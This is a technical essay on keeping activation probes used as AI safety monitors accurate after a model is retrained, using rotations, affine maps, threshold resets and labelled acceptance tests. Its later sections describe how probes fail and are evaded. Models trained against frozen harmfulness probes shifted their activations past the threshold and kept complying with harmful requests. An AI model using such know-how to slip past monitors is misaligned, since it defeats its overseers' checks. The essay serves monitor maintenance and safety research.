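Suppose the old activations have two coordinates. The first, x₁, is the class label, +1 or −1 with equal probability, plus noise with standard deviation 0.5. The second, x₂, is a nuisance variable with standard deviation 2, independent of the class. The probe uses only x₁, so w = (1, 0) and b = 0. The class means of its output are 2 apart, so the separation d is 2/0.5 = 4 and the AUC is Φ(4/√2) = 0.998.

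Training then adds the nuisance to the first coordinate, so the new activation is (x₁ + x₂, x₂) and the frozen probe reads x₁ + x₂. The class means are still 2 apart, but the noise grows to √(0.25 + 4) = 2.06. The separation falls to 0.97 and the AUC to 0.754.

To find the best rotation we need the cross-covariance. The variance of x₁ over both classes together is 1 + 0.25 = 1.25 and that of x₂ is 4, so per pair

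S = [[1.25, 0], [4, 4]].

For a rotation by an angle θ, tr(RSᵀ) is 5.25 cos θ + 4 sin θ. This is largest when tan θ = 4/5.25, at θ = 37.3 degrees, where it equals 6.60. The singular values of S, 5.73 and 0.87, also sum to 6.60, as the derivation requires.

After this rotation, the first coordinate is 0.80(x₁ + x₂) − 0.61x₂, or 0.80x₁ + 0.19x₂. Most of the nuisance is gone, the separation is 2.90 and the AUC is 0.980. The exact inverse subtracts the second coordinate from the first, which recovers x₁ and restores the AUC to 0.998.

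How much the rotation has repaired depends on what we count:

| Measure | Original | Frozen probe | After rotation | Share of the loss regained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.998 | 0.754 | 0.980 | 93% |
| Accuracy, threshold at zero | 97.7% | 68.6% | 92.6% | 82% |
| Recall at a 1% false-positive rate | 95% | 9% | 72% | 73% |
| Separation of the classes, d | 4.00 | 0.97 | 2.90 | 64% |

AUC makes the rotation look most effective because it hardly rises once the classes are well separated. After the rotation, a monitor with a strict false-positive limit would still miss 28% of the positives, compared with 5% before training. Saying that a rotation repairs "most" or "half" of the drift therefore means little without saying which measure was used.

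The example also shows why Procrustes doesn't find the best rotation for a particular probe. The next table compares four angles by their average squared error over both coordinates and by the AUC they give this probe.

| Rotation | Squared error per pair | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| 0° (no repair) | 4.00 | 0.754 |
| 26.6° (reverses the turn in the polar decomposition) | 1.53 | 0.897 |
| 37.3° (Procrustes) | 1.30 | 0.980 |
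| 45° | 1.42 | 0.998 |

At 45 degrees the first coordinate is 0.71(x₁ + x₂) − 0.71x₂ = 0.71x₁, which contains no nuisance. The scores are smaller than the original ones but rank the inputs in exactly the same order. Procrustes gives a different angle because 45 degrees fits the second coordinate slightly worse, and the fit does not take into account which coordinate the probe uses.

If some affine map restores a single linear probe's ranking, some rotation does too, because a rotation can carry any direction onto any other. But no rotation undoes the shear for all the activations. The polar decomposition shows that after any rotation, one direction would still be stretched by a factor of 1.62 and the perpendicular one shrunk to 0.62. The principal variances show this before any fit, since a rotation would preserve them and they changed from 4 and 1.25 in the old activations to 8.67 and 0.58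 in the new ones.

### From rank 1 to a full map

Dingeto tested maps with different amounts of freedom, beyond just a rotation and an affine map. Some were limited by rank, the number of independent directions on which a matrix acts. Maps of rank 1 and rank 4 recovered almost none of the lost accuracy, a pure rotation recovered about half, and what Dingeto describes as non-orthogonal change of rank 16 to 64 restored nearly all of it.

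The sweep covers three pairs of models. In two pairs, the models come from different random seeds. Only the third compares a model with a later checkpoint of the same run, which is the case a probe's maintainer faces. Dingeto charts the results and describes them in words such as "about half", without giving the accuracies.

The main text refers to half of the drift, but the chart shows recovered accuracy. If the probes had to pick one of the 20 character names in Dingeto's stories and were initially right nearly every time, recovering half the accuracy would leave them right about half the time. That is far better than the 5% expected from guessing, but useless for most monitoring. The same rotation might have looked better if Dingeto had used AUC, for the reason given in the shear example.

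Dingeto doesn't define the limited-rank maps either. The description allows at least three meanings.

- **The whole map has rank k.** The estimate of the old activation then varies along only k directions, and everything else stays at its average. With 256 numbers per activation, a map of rank 64 keeps a quarter of the directions.
- **The map is the identity plus a correction of rank k.** It leaves the new activations as they are except for a change that acts on k directions.
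- **The map is the Procrustes rotation plus a correction of rank k.** It first turns everything and then adjusts k directions.

In the shear example, the rank of the exact repair, [[1, −1], [0, 1]], depends on what we count. The whole map has rank 2. As a correction to the identity, the repair has rank 1, because it only subtracts the second coordinate from the first. As a correction to the 37-degree rotation, it has rank 2.

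Dingeto's low-rank maps seem to be whole maps of rising rank, since a list elsewhere in the paper describes the sweep as running from rank 1 to full affine. The phrase about non-orthogonal change suggests a correction instead, perhaps to the rotation. But a rotation plus a rank-1 correction should recover at least about as much as the rotation alone, and Dingeto's rank-1 maps recovered almost nothing, so the order of the results fits the other two meanings better. This is an inference from the wording, and checking the code could settle it.

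The choice affects what the sweep shows about training. If a rotation plus a rank-16 correction restores a probe, training has mostly rotated the space and changed a few directions in some other way. If a whole map of rank 16 restores it, what the probe reads lies within 16 directions that the map can predict, but the other directions may have changed in any way. The sweep therefore doesn't establish that the drift beyond rotation is small.

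### Why a rank-1 map fails a probe that reads one direction

The failure at rank 1 is surprising because a two-class linear probe uses only one direction. The repaired probe has weights Aᵀw, so there is always a rank-1 map that works exactly as well as the full map. It computes the score given by those weights and writes it along w. There are two likely reasons why Dingeto's fit didn't find this map, though Dingeto tests neither.

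The fit covers all the activations and doesn't use w. The best whole map of rank k predicts the old activations by ordinary least squares, then keeps only the top k principal directions of the predictions. If the property lies in a direction with little variance, the second step removes it. In the shear example, x₂ has variance 4 and x₁ only 1.25, so the best rank-1 map keeps the nuisance and drops the class. The probe then gives every input the same score, and its AUC is 0.5, below the 0.754 it had with no repair. A rank-1 map that predicts the old probe's scores restores the AUC to 0.998.

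The other reason is that a probe for many classes can use many directions. It computes one score per class and picks the highest. Only the differences between the scores matter, so a probe for K classes can use up to K − 1 directions. Dingeto fitted such probes to each type of fact in a separate monitoring experiment on the story models. Each story mentions one of 20 names, one of 12 places and one of 12 objects before the point where the probe reads. Probes for all three could use up to 19 + 11 + 11 = 41 directions, which falls between 16 and 64. The match may be a coincidence, since Dingeto doesn't say that the sweep used these probes.

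If either explanation is right, the rank of 16 to 64 reflects the fitting method and the questions the probe is used to answer as much as the drift, so it may not be the rank needed to repair a single harmfulness probe. Someone maintaining such a probe can regress its old scores on the new activations, as in the affine repair, without choosing a rank.

### One rotation between separately trained models

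McCann's evidence comes mainly from nine Pythia-70M models that share an architecture but started from different random weights. Each activation vector has 512 numbers. McCann trained sparse autoencoders, the feature dictionaries described earlier, on these models' activations, then applied the dictionary from one model to another model.

The main score, explained variance, is 1 when the dictionary reconstructs an activation perfectly, 0 when it does no better than predicting the mean, and negative when it does worse. When the dictionaries were applied directly to another model, their average scores ranged from −2.11 to 0.75, depending on the layer. A single Procrustes rotation, fitted on one batch of activations, raised the scores to between 0.85 and 0.99. McCann concludes that the models compute the same function in coordinates that differ by a random rotation.

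That is a much stronger result for rotations than Dingeto's. But explained variance is a poor guide to what happens to a probe, because it weights each direction by its variance. If a direction that holds 1% of the variance disappears entirely, the score drops by only 0.01, but a probe on that direction would be useless.

McCann ran a control on a toy transformer with 104,000 parameters, trained to match brackets. The dictionaries scored 0.94 to 0.98 on random noise with the same mean and covariance as real activations, and 0.976 to 0.990 on rotated activations from another model. Most of a high score therefore comes from the right overall distribution, so a high score is weak evidence that the rotation matched each activation to its counterpart.

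Another of McCann's measures is more relevant to probes, because each feature in these dictionaries fires according to a linear score with negative values set to zero, which makes it close to a probe itself. McCann ran the same texts through both models and correlated how strongly each feature fired. Between the Pythia models, the average correlation ranged across layers from 0.01 to 0.08 without a rotation and from 0.25 to 0.44 with one. At the best layer, about half of the features reached a correlation above 0.5, and at the worst only 15% did. The remaining mismatch isn't small for anyone who relies on individual directions, though McCann describes it as a small residual. It agrees quite well with Dingeto's "about half".

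One of the two same-run comparisons in McCann's paper tested a dictionary for layer 3 of a Pythia model across almost all of pretraining, from step 3,000 to step 143,000. The dictionary's score, measured as variance explained, was 0.907 on its own checkpoint and −0.86 on the other. A rotation raised the second score to 0.73, recovering 90% of the loss. The unexplained variance was still almost three times as large as on the dictionary's own checkpoint (27% versus 9%). In the LessWrong post *Features of SAEs are universal*, McCann calls this result the most dubious part of the experiment because it covers one layer of one model and one pair of checkpoints.

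In the other comparison, the toy model trained from step 30,000 to step 58,000. The old dictionaries still scored 0.90 to 0.95 without repair, and a rotation raised their scores to 0.98 to 0.999.

The measures and model pairs line up as follows.

| Study and pair | Measure | No repair | After rotation | Full repair or own model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| McCann, Pythia, different seeds | Explained variance | −2.11 to 0.75 | 0.85 to 0.99 | not given as a range |
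| McCann, Pythia, different seeds | Correlation of feature firing | 0.01 to 0.08 | 0.25 to 0.44 | not reported |
| McCann, Pythia, same run | Explained variance | −0.86 | 0.73 | 0.907 |
| Dingeto, two pairs of seeds and one later checkpoint | Probe accuracy | near chance | about half regained | nearly all regained |

McCann doesn't fit an affine map for comparison, so we don't know how much better one would have done. Duan's 111 repairs don't help here, because Duan doesn't specify the type of map. After Billa removed the best rotation, the activations still differed, most of all near the output. Fine-tuning therefore does more than rotate the activations, at least in the later layers, but Billa didn't test how the remaining difference affects a probe.

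### How far the rotation turns

McCann also measured the size of each fitted rotation R as its distance from the identity matrix (the square root of the summed squared differences between the two matrices' entries). For an orthogonal matrix, the squared distance is 2d − 2tr(R), where d is the activation width. A random rotation has a trace near zero, so its distance should be about √(2d), which is 32.0 for Pythia-70M. The rotations between separately trained models had an average distance of 31.99.

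For the two checkpoints of one Pythia run, the distance was 16.8. McCann reads this as half of a random rotation, but an angle is easier to interpret. The trace divided by d is the average cosine between a direction and its rotated image. Here it is 0.72, which corresponds to a turn of about 44 degrees. For comparison, the safety direction in Tsatsos's models turned by 17 to 35 degrees after distillation or instruction tuning.

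But these distances can overstate the drift. If activations hardly vary along some directions, the pairs contain almost no information about how to rotate those directions, so that part of the fitted rotation is arbitrary. This may have happened at the input of McCann's toy model, where the distance was 10.4, close to the 11.3 expected of a random rotation, yet the old dictionary still worked well without any repair. The model's inputs consist of nine meaningful tokens and six position signals, which can fill only a small part of a 64-dimensional space. A large fitted rotation is therefore not evidence that a probe has gone stale. The frozen-probe test checks for that directly.

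McCann presents as a puzzle that the dictionary vectors of different Pythia models already matched closely before any rotation, with an average best cosine of 0.91 to 0.93 at the middle layers. This is also hard to reconcile with random rotations. If the models' coordinates differ by a random rotation, their dictionary vectors should too, and in 512 dimensions even the best match among about 4,000 unrelated vectors would have a cosine below 0.2. The vectors may match because the dictionaries started from the same random vectors and changed little during training. McCann doesn't discuss this possibility, and the reconstruction scores deserve some caution until someone checks it.

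### Which map to try with the pairs available

An affine map can do everything a rotation can, so the only reason to prefer a rotation is a shortage of pairs. A rotation helps then mainly because it can't magnify anything, and no entry of its matrix exceeds 1. Least squares has to estimate a weight for each direction of the new activations, and where a direction has little variance, the estimate can be far too large. The smaller number of parameters matters less, since a rotation for Qwen2.5-7B still has 6.4 million of them, half as many as the matrix of an affine map.

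This worked badly when Rinaldi and colleagues used maps fitted on paired activations to transfer the weight change from fine-tuning one image model to another, wider one. Without the transferred change, the wider model classified 58.8% of images correctly on average over eight datasets.

| Map | Fitted on 64 images | Fitted on 320 images |
|---|---|---|
| Unpenalised linear map | 4.5% | 4.7% |
| Linear map, then the nearest rotation | 60.9% | 62.8% |
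| Procrustes rotation | 63.3% | 65.4% |

The unpenalised map made the transferred weight change far too large, and the model broke. Converting the map to the nearest rotation afterwards helped, but less than fitting a rotation from the start, because the first fit had already overfitted to noise. This is only indirect evidence about probes, because transferring a weight change takes two maps, one for a layer's inputs and one for its outputs, and their errors compound. The comparison also didn't include a version of this linear map with a ridge penalty. In a related method that Rinaldi and colleagues tested on 64 images, adding a penalty raised accuracy from 52.3% to 59.6%, so a penalty can prevent much of the damage.

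With fewer pairs than dimensions, even the rotation isn't fully determined, because some of the singular values dₖ are zero and any rotation of the corresponding directions fits equally well. *A Step Towards Forgetting* (2026), which studies single training updates to an OLMo model, fits the rotation on activations from prompts about 16 entities, confines it to the directions those activations span, and leaves every other direction unchanged. This is reasonable for two checkpoints that are close together, since the directions without data have probably changed little, but not for models from different seeds. The paper also fits its rotation without subtracting the means, so the average activation counts as one more vector to align. For a monitor, it is safer to subtract the means and correct the offset separately.

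There is a useful compromise between the two kinds of map. Instead of penalising large entries in A, one can penalise its distance from the fitted rotation, by adding λ|A − R|² to the squared error. The solution is

A = (S + λR)(C + λI)⁻¹.

A very large λ gives the rotation, and λ = 0 gives ordinary least squares. Where the data are thin, this penalty pulls the map towards the rotation, whereas the usual ridge penalty pulls it towards zero. Neither Dingeto nor McCann tried this penalty, so its value for stale probes is untested.

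As a rough guide, based on this arithmetic and not on a direct comparison with probes:

| Number of pairs | What to try first |
|---|---|
| Far fewer than d | Correct the mean, then try a rotation confined to the directions the data span |
| Between about d and 3d | A rotation, then an affine map with a penalty that pulls it towards that rotation |
| More than about 5d | An affine map with a light ridge penalty |

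For Qwen2.5-7B, 5d is about 18,000 pairs. Regressing the old scores of a single probe doesn't reduce this number, because that regression also has d weights to estimate. To see whether the affine map's extra freedom helps, the maintainer can compare each map's repaired scores with the old scores on held-out pairs, as when choosing the ridge penalty.

When pairs are scarce, it is usually better to collect more than to rely on a rotation. A rotation is mainly useful when that isn't possible, for example when the old checkpoint is gone and only a small set of saved activations remains, or when the prompts that matter are rare.

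## Checking the repaired probe and keeping it accurate as training goes on

Fitting a map without labels makes the repaired probe's scores resemble the old ones, but the maintainer needs labelled examples to check whether the probe still detects the property. If a monitor uses a fixed threshold, the maintainer also needs to check that threshold, because a repair can restore the AUC and still leave the threshold in the wrong place.

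### The acceptance test

The repaired probe should be tested on a small labelled set not used to fit the probe or the map, set the ridge penalty, or choose the kind of map. The test compares three scores on this set: the original probe on the old checkpoint, the same probe without repair on the new checkpoint, and the repaired probe on the new checkpoint. The repaired probe should clearly beat the unrepaired one and come close to the original score. It is best to decide how close is close enough before seeing the results.

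AUC measures whether the ranking has recovered, and recall at false-positive rates of 1% and 5% measures the share of positives a usable monitor would catch. Duan judged repairs by AUC alone, so we don't know how much recall they restored or whether the old thresholds still worked. Duan's list of repairs included recalibrating the scores, and no cell needed it. But the usual recalibration methods don't change the order of the scores, so they can't raise AUC, and under Duan's criterion they could never have repaired a probe that realignment had failed to repair.

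With a few hundred labelled positives, the tester can measure a change in recall more precisely by comparing the original and repaired probes' decisions prompt by prompt. With 200 positives, a measured recall of 75% has a standard error of about 3 percentage points, and the difference between two independent measurements has a standard error of 4.3 points. Suppose instead that both probes score the same 200 prompts, and the repaired probe misses 14 that the original caught and catches 6 that the original missed. Recall has then fallen by 4 points, with a standard error of only 2.2 points.

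### Resetting the threshold

Suppose a monitor flags every prompt that scores above zero. Three harmful prompts score 2.0, 1.2 and 0.8, and three harmless ones score −0.7, −1.5 and −2.2. Further training lowers every score by 2.5, so the harmful prompts now score −0.5, −1.3 and −1.7, and the harmless ones −3.2, −4.0 and −4.7. Every harmful prompt still scores higher than every harmless one, so the AUC is still 1, but the monitor misses all three harmful prompts. Lowering the threshold to −2.5 would catch them again without any false alarms.

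A map with a constant term corrects this kind of shift, but fitting the map by regression creates another threshold problem. Regression keeps only the part of the old score that it can predict, so the repaired scores vary less than the old ones. If the map explains 80% of the variance in the old scores, a prompt that used to score 3.5 above the average will now score about 2.8 above it. With an average of −3 and a threshold of zero, the prompt's score falls from 0.5 to about −0.2, and the monitor no longer flags it. This shrinkage affects rare positives most, because they usually lie far from the average.

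The maintainer therefore has to choose the threshold again after each repair, preferably using different examples from those used to measure the final recall. Dingeto checked how much this separation matters for a monitor that flags false statements about a model's activations. Recall was 0.88 with a threshold set on separate data so that 90% of flags were correct, and 0.86 with a threshold tuned on the evaluation data, so tuning on the evaluation data gave no advantage. That test used 2,800 activations. With a few hundred examples, a threshold tuned on the evaluation data would be more likely to score well by chance.

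It may be possible to set the threshold without labels. If at most 0.1% of ordinary traffic is harmful, a threshold that flags the top 1% of traffic has a false-positive rate between 0.9% and 1%. Measuring recall still requires labelled harmful examples.

### How repairs fail

A map fitted on ordinary traffic can appear accurate but fail on the cases the monitor is meant to catch. Suppose harmful prompts differ from harmless ones by 5 units along one direction of the new activations, and harmless prompts hardly vary along it. If 10 of 10,000 pairs are harmful, the variance along that direction is about 0.025. With a ridge penalty of λ/n = 0.1, the fitted coefficient is 0.025/(0.025 + 0.1), or 20%, of the required value. With 500 harmful pairs, it is 92%.

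A repaired probe can closely match the old probe's scores on ordinary traffic but give lower scores on known positives. The average error won't reveal this, because only one pair in a thousand has a large error. The held-out pairs should therefore include many prompts that the old probe flagged.

If there are too few pairs for the width of the activations, the map fits those pairs much better than held-out ones. Without a penalty, the held-out error is about (n/(n − d))² times the error on the fitting pairs, where n is the number of independent pairs and d is the width of the activations. This ratio is 4 when n is 2d, 1.6 when n is 5d and 1.2 when n is 10d. If a maintainer has 20,000 pairs for Qwen2.5-7B, where d is 3,584, and still finds a ratio of 4, the pairs carry only as much information as about 7,000 independent ones, perhaps because many come from neighbouring tokens. A large ratio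 can also mean that the held-out texts are of a different kind from the fitting texts.

Errors also build up when a maintainer chains maps. After each update, it is tempting to fit a map from the new checkpoint to the previous one and apply all the earlier maps after it. Every map adds some error. Suppose each adds independent noise equal to 5% of the variance of the probe's scores within a class, and the original probe separated the classes by three standard deviations:

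| Repair | Separation | AUC | Recall at a 1% false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original probe | 3.00 | 0.983 | 75% |
| One direct map | 2.93 | 0.981 | 73% |
| Chain of five maps | 2.68 | 0.971 | 64% |
| Chain of ten maps | 2.45 | 0.958 | 55% |

After ten updates, the AUC still looks acceptable, but the monitor misses 45% of the positives instead of 25%. Each map may pass a check against the previous checkpoint, so the maintainer will see the decline only by comparing the repaired scores with the original ones.

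Even after a long run of training, a direct least-squares fit with enough pairs has an average squared error no higher than a chain's, although neighbouring checkpoints resemble each other more than distant ones do. This is because applying several affine maps in a row amounts to applying one affine map, and the direct fit minimises squared error over all affine maps, including that one. A chain makes sense only if the original activations are gone. Duan fitted every map directly between the base model and its updated version, so the benchmark doesn't show how fast a chain would get worse.

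### What to store

To fit directly to the original checkpoint, the maintainer has to save some things before training continues:

- the texts, as exact token sequences that include any chat-template markers, with the layer and token position the probe reads;
- the original activations at those positions or, for a single linear probe, just its scores;
- the probe's weights, offset, standardisation values and threshold;
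- the numerical precision and software version that produced the activations;
- the labelled acceptance set, with the original probe's scores on it.

The saved activations take little space. In Qwen2.5-7B, one activation takes about 7 kilobytes at 16-bit precision, so 18,000 take about 130 megabytes per layer. A single probe's scores on the same texts would take only 72 kilobytes, but the activations can also be used to repair probes fitted to them later.

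The old checkpoint, roughly 15 gigabytes for a model of this size, is also worth keeping. Users will eventually send kinds of prompts that the saved texts don't cover, and only the old checkpoint can produce the original activations for those.

### When to test again

Duan recommends testing monitors after every fine-tuning update and running quick spot checks after quantization. If training is continuous, the maintainer has to choose how often to test. Dingeto's probes were near chance after 1,500 steps, so that interval is far too long for a similar model, but no published result gives a safe interval for large models.

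When to check the probe also depends on the type of training. In *Trait-Space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026) tracked the average activation of 7- to 9-billion-parameter models along fixed directions. It kept moving for about 60 steps under LoRA but levelled off within 10 steps under full fine-tuning, which trains all the weights. A first check at step 50 would therefore come partway through the drift under LoRA, but after most of the change under full fine-tuning.

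Between labelled tests, a maintainer can quickly check the probe without labels by running the saved texts through the latest checkpoint and correlating the current probe's scores with the original ones. A falling correlation means the probe no longer ranks texts as it used to, and a change in the share of texts above the threshold means the threshold has shifted relative to the scores. This check only measures agreement with the original scores, so it can't replace the labelled test.

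### Predicting which probes to test first

A developer with many monitors may want to know which ones an update is likely to break. Duan trained several standard regression models to predict the change in AUC from information available before anyone tests the updated model. The inputs included the monitor, layer and type of update, the probe's original accuracy, and measures of how the classes were arranged in the base model's activations. Duan compared these models with lookup tables, which predict the average change among similar cells, such as those with the same monitor and layer.

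Duan scored both by rank correlation, which is 1 if the predicted order of damage matches the real one and 0 if the two are unrelated. Each test left out all the cells of one group during training:

| Group left out | Best lookup table | Best learned predictor | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| One update | 0.632 | 0.724 | 0.092 |
| One monitor | 0.617 | 0.669 | 0.053 |
| One model | 0.643 | 0.669 | 0.026 |
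| One family of updates | 0.581 | 0.717 | 0.136 |

The predictor met the criterion for success that Duan had set, a gain of 0.05 in at least two of the four tests. But it showed no clear gain on an unseen model, the case that would matter most to a developer with a new model. The benchmark had only two models, so each prediction for an unseen model relied on training data from just the other one.

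The gains for unseen updates and families may also be too high. When Duan left out a LoRA adapter, its nearly identical merged version stayed in the training data, and vice versa. The learned predictor's inputs described each update's purpose, so it could match the omitted version to the one it was trained on, while the lookup tables had to use broader averages.

The predictor's average error was about 0.024 in AUC, half the 0.05 drop that Duan counted as big. That is accurate enough for deciding what to test first, which is the only use Duan recommends, but not for skipping tests. The predictor may also save little computation, because one run of the prompts through the updated model gives the activations for every layer, and scoring more linear probes on them adds almost no computation. It saves more work when each test needs new labels from people.

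### What general drift measures add

Some researchers measure drift in the model as a whole rather than checking a particular probe. Nghiem and colleagues built a monitor to detect emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on narrow bad examples, such as harmful medical advice, starts to behave badly in unrelated conversations. They extracted seven directions from the original model, for traits such as honesty, harmlessness and power-seeking. At each checkpoint they ran 115 neutral prompts, averaged the activations and measured how far the average had moved along each direction. They then used a regression to predict the rate of misaligned answers from these seven numbers.

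On 468 checkpoints from datasets that weren't used to fit the regression, the monitor missed 1.8% of the dangerous checkpoints and raised a false alarm on 2.0% of the safe ones. Its warnings usually came at the same checkpoint as the bad behaviour, with a median lead of zero steps.

The monitor measures shifts of the mean along fixed directions, the kind of change that breaks a fixed threshold. But the size of such a shift is weak evidence of whether the model has become dangerous. Nghiem and colleagues fine-tuned models on risky advice about extreme sports and, in separate runs, on harmless answers to the same prompts. Harmless training moved the mean 72% as far as risky training did in LLaMA and 65% as far in Qwen. But across all four models, at most 0.5% of answers were misaligned after harmless training, compared with 7.4% to 26.4% after risky training.

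Long runs make this worse because harmless drift has more time to grow. Nghiem and colleagues added a long harmless run to the calibration data and included inputs that depend on the training step. The monitor then missed no dangerous checkpoints in the longer runs and raised few false alarms on most of the harmless ones. An alarm based on the size of drift similarly needs a baseline for how far the model moves in a harmless run of the same length.

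Their results include another case where the ranking transfers but the threshold does not. When they applied monitors calibrated on LoRA to full fine-tuning, the AUC was still 0.92 to 0.93, but at the old threshold the monitors missed about 22% of the dangerous checkpoints.

*The Geometric Canary* (Raju, 2026) proposes a measure that takes the cosine distance between the activations for every pair of texts in each model, computes the rank correlation between the two lists of distances, and subtracts it from 1. Between 23 base models and their instruction-tuned versions, this measure averaged 25.1%, compared with 12.9% for one based on centered kernel alignment (CKA), the similarity score mentioned earlier. Raju concludes that the new measure is about twice as sensitive, but the two have different scales, so a larger number doesn't by itself mean better detection.

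The measures differ less when tested against actual losses of accuracy. Raju added increasing amounts of noise to the activations of 26 text-embedding models and compared each measure with the drop in a classifier's accuracy. The rank correlations were 0.927 for Raju's measure, 0.937 for CKA and 0.935 for Procrustes distance, the mismatch that remains after the best rotation. With the same 5% alarm level for all three, Procrustes distance raised false alarms in 44% of cases where accuracy had hardly fallen, compared with 7.3% for the other two. (A figure in the paper gives slightly lower rates, 38.7% and 6.5%.) When Raju instead set each alarm level to give a 5% false-alarm rate, Procrustes distance detected 85.4% of real problems and Raju's measure 90.2%, so most of the false alarms from Procrustes distance came from a badly chosen alarm level.

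A more basic problem for frozen probes, which Billa's measurements share, is that all three measures show zero drift under a pure rotation. Raju's claim that the new measure, unlike the other two, can detect rotations holds for a version that splits the activation's coordinates into two halves, but the formula given for the drift experiments compares distances between whole activations. The noise test also seems to have used a new classifier at each noise level, in which case its accuracy would measure lost information, not whether a probe had gone stale. The correlation between a probe's old and new scores is a better guide to whether that probe still works.

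### Realignment and its alternatives

Realignment has several competitors, with different needs:

| Method | Labels | Other needs | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| New threshold | None, if positives are rare in ordinary traffic | One run through the new model | Doesn't restore the ranking |
| Realignment | None for fitting | Old activations or scores, and many pairs | Keeps the old probe's errors |
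| Refitting | The original labelled set, if still valid | One run through the new model | Changes the scale of the scores |
| Continuous updating | The same labels after every update | New activations each time | Cost grows with the number of updates |
| Auxiliary heads | A correct answer for each training text | Control over training | Must continue throughout training |

If the original labels are still available and describe the input, refitting a probe takes less computing than realignment and doesn't need the old checkpoint. Duan's probes needed only a few hundred labels, while an affine map for the larger model needs about 18,000 pairs. Duan ranks full refitting as the most expensive repair because of the labels, but a developer who kept them doesn't have to pay for them again. Realignment is the better choice when the labels are missing or out of date, or when one map can repair many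 probes on the same layer.

Developers could refit a probe that monitors a model in training after every update to the model. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) describes this procedure. The researchers first fitted a linear probe for 5,000 steps on 750 harmful and 750 harmless answers. After each update to the language model, they recomputed the activations and fitted the probe for another 2,000 steps, starting from its current weights. Fitting a new probe from scratch each time gave similar results, so the main benefit of reusing the probe's weights is that it takes fewer steps.

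Dingeto's auxiliary heads change the model itself, and the content they protect fades if training continues without them. Applying the heads only every tenth step kept the AUC of fresh probes at 0.849 and 0.900 for the two groups of words after 2,000 steps, compared with 0.789 and 0.812 without heads. The effect on word identity was much larger, with 89.1% accuracy compared with 16.9% without heads. These results come from one run, and Dingeto didn't measure how much applying the heads occasionally affected the model's predictions.

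With 512 words to track, a simple version of the heads reached a low loss by predicting that every word was absent, and fresh probes could not read any of the words. Giving equal weight to present and absent words fixed this. Heads added late in training learn slowly, and the loss for word identity was still near chance after 400 steps. Dingeto could compute the correct answers directly from the text, but for a property such as harmfulness, somebody would have to label the training data.

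Auxiliary heads don't replace realignment. Dingeto measured their effect only with newly trained probes, so a developer would still need one of the other methods to track the drift.

### When the probe's score is part of the training loss

The evidence for realignment so far comes mainly from training that did not target the probe's score. Training does target the score when developers use a probe as a training signal. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* fine-tuned models of 7 to 14 billion parameters to lower the scores of probes for harmfulness or dishonesty. One loss term penalized scores above −1, and a second limited changes to the model's answers on ordinary requests.

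When models were trained against frozen harmfulness probes, the probe loss fell to zero, but the models' compliance with harmful requests stayed above 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 1. The activations for harmful and harmless answers had moved together to the safe side of the probe's boundary and were still separable. The scores shifted as in the earlier example, but this happened in a real model, and the loss directly rewarded the shift. Resetting the threshold might have made the probe useful again, but further training against it could have moved the scores past the new threshold too.

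When the researchers updated the probes after every step, harmful compliance fell. In the honesty experiment, the share of honest answers under pressure rose from 0.47 to 0.63 with a single linear probe per layer. During the 50 steps of the harmfulness runs, the updated probes' weights rotated by up to about 90 degrees. Some of that rotation may come from repeatedly refitting the probes rather than from changes in the model, since different weights can separate the same classes about equally well.

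After the models were trained against a single linear probe, newly trained linear probes could still detect harmfulness and dishonesty. The AUC for harmfulness went from 0.88 to 0.87 in Mistral and from 0.89 to 0.90 in Llama. For dishonesty, it went from 0.99 to 0.98.

That is encouraging, but the main test used answers from an existing dataset. It shows that the tuned model still distinguishes harmful from harmless text it reads, but this may not be true of text it writes. Some of what probes detect may also be topic rather than harm. In one example, the tuned model responded to a request for bomb-making instructions with a harmless recipe, and a fresh probe gave its highest scores to the word "bomb".

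The updates in this study used labelled answers. Duan tested label-free realignment only under ordinary fine-tuning, so those tests don't show whether it would work when a model is trained against the probe. It may not work, because realignment reproduces the old probe's mistakes and this kind of training rewards answers that trigger them. The model may also write kinds of answer that were absent from the texts used to fit the map. And if the developer puts the repaired probe back into the loss, there are no labels to correct its errors from one update to the next.

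A developer who trains against a probe therefore needs current labels for the model's own answers. A second probe kept out of the loss may help, but training can also change what it reads, so it needs the same labelled test.
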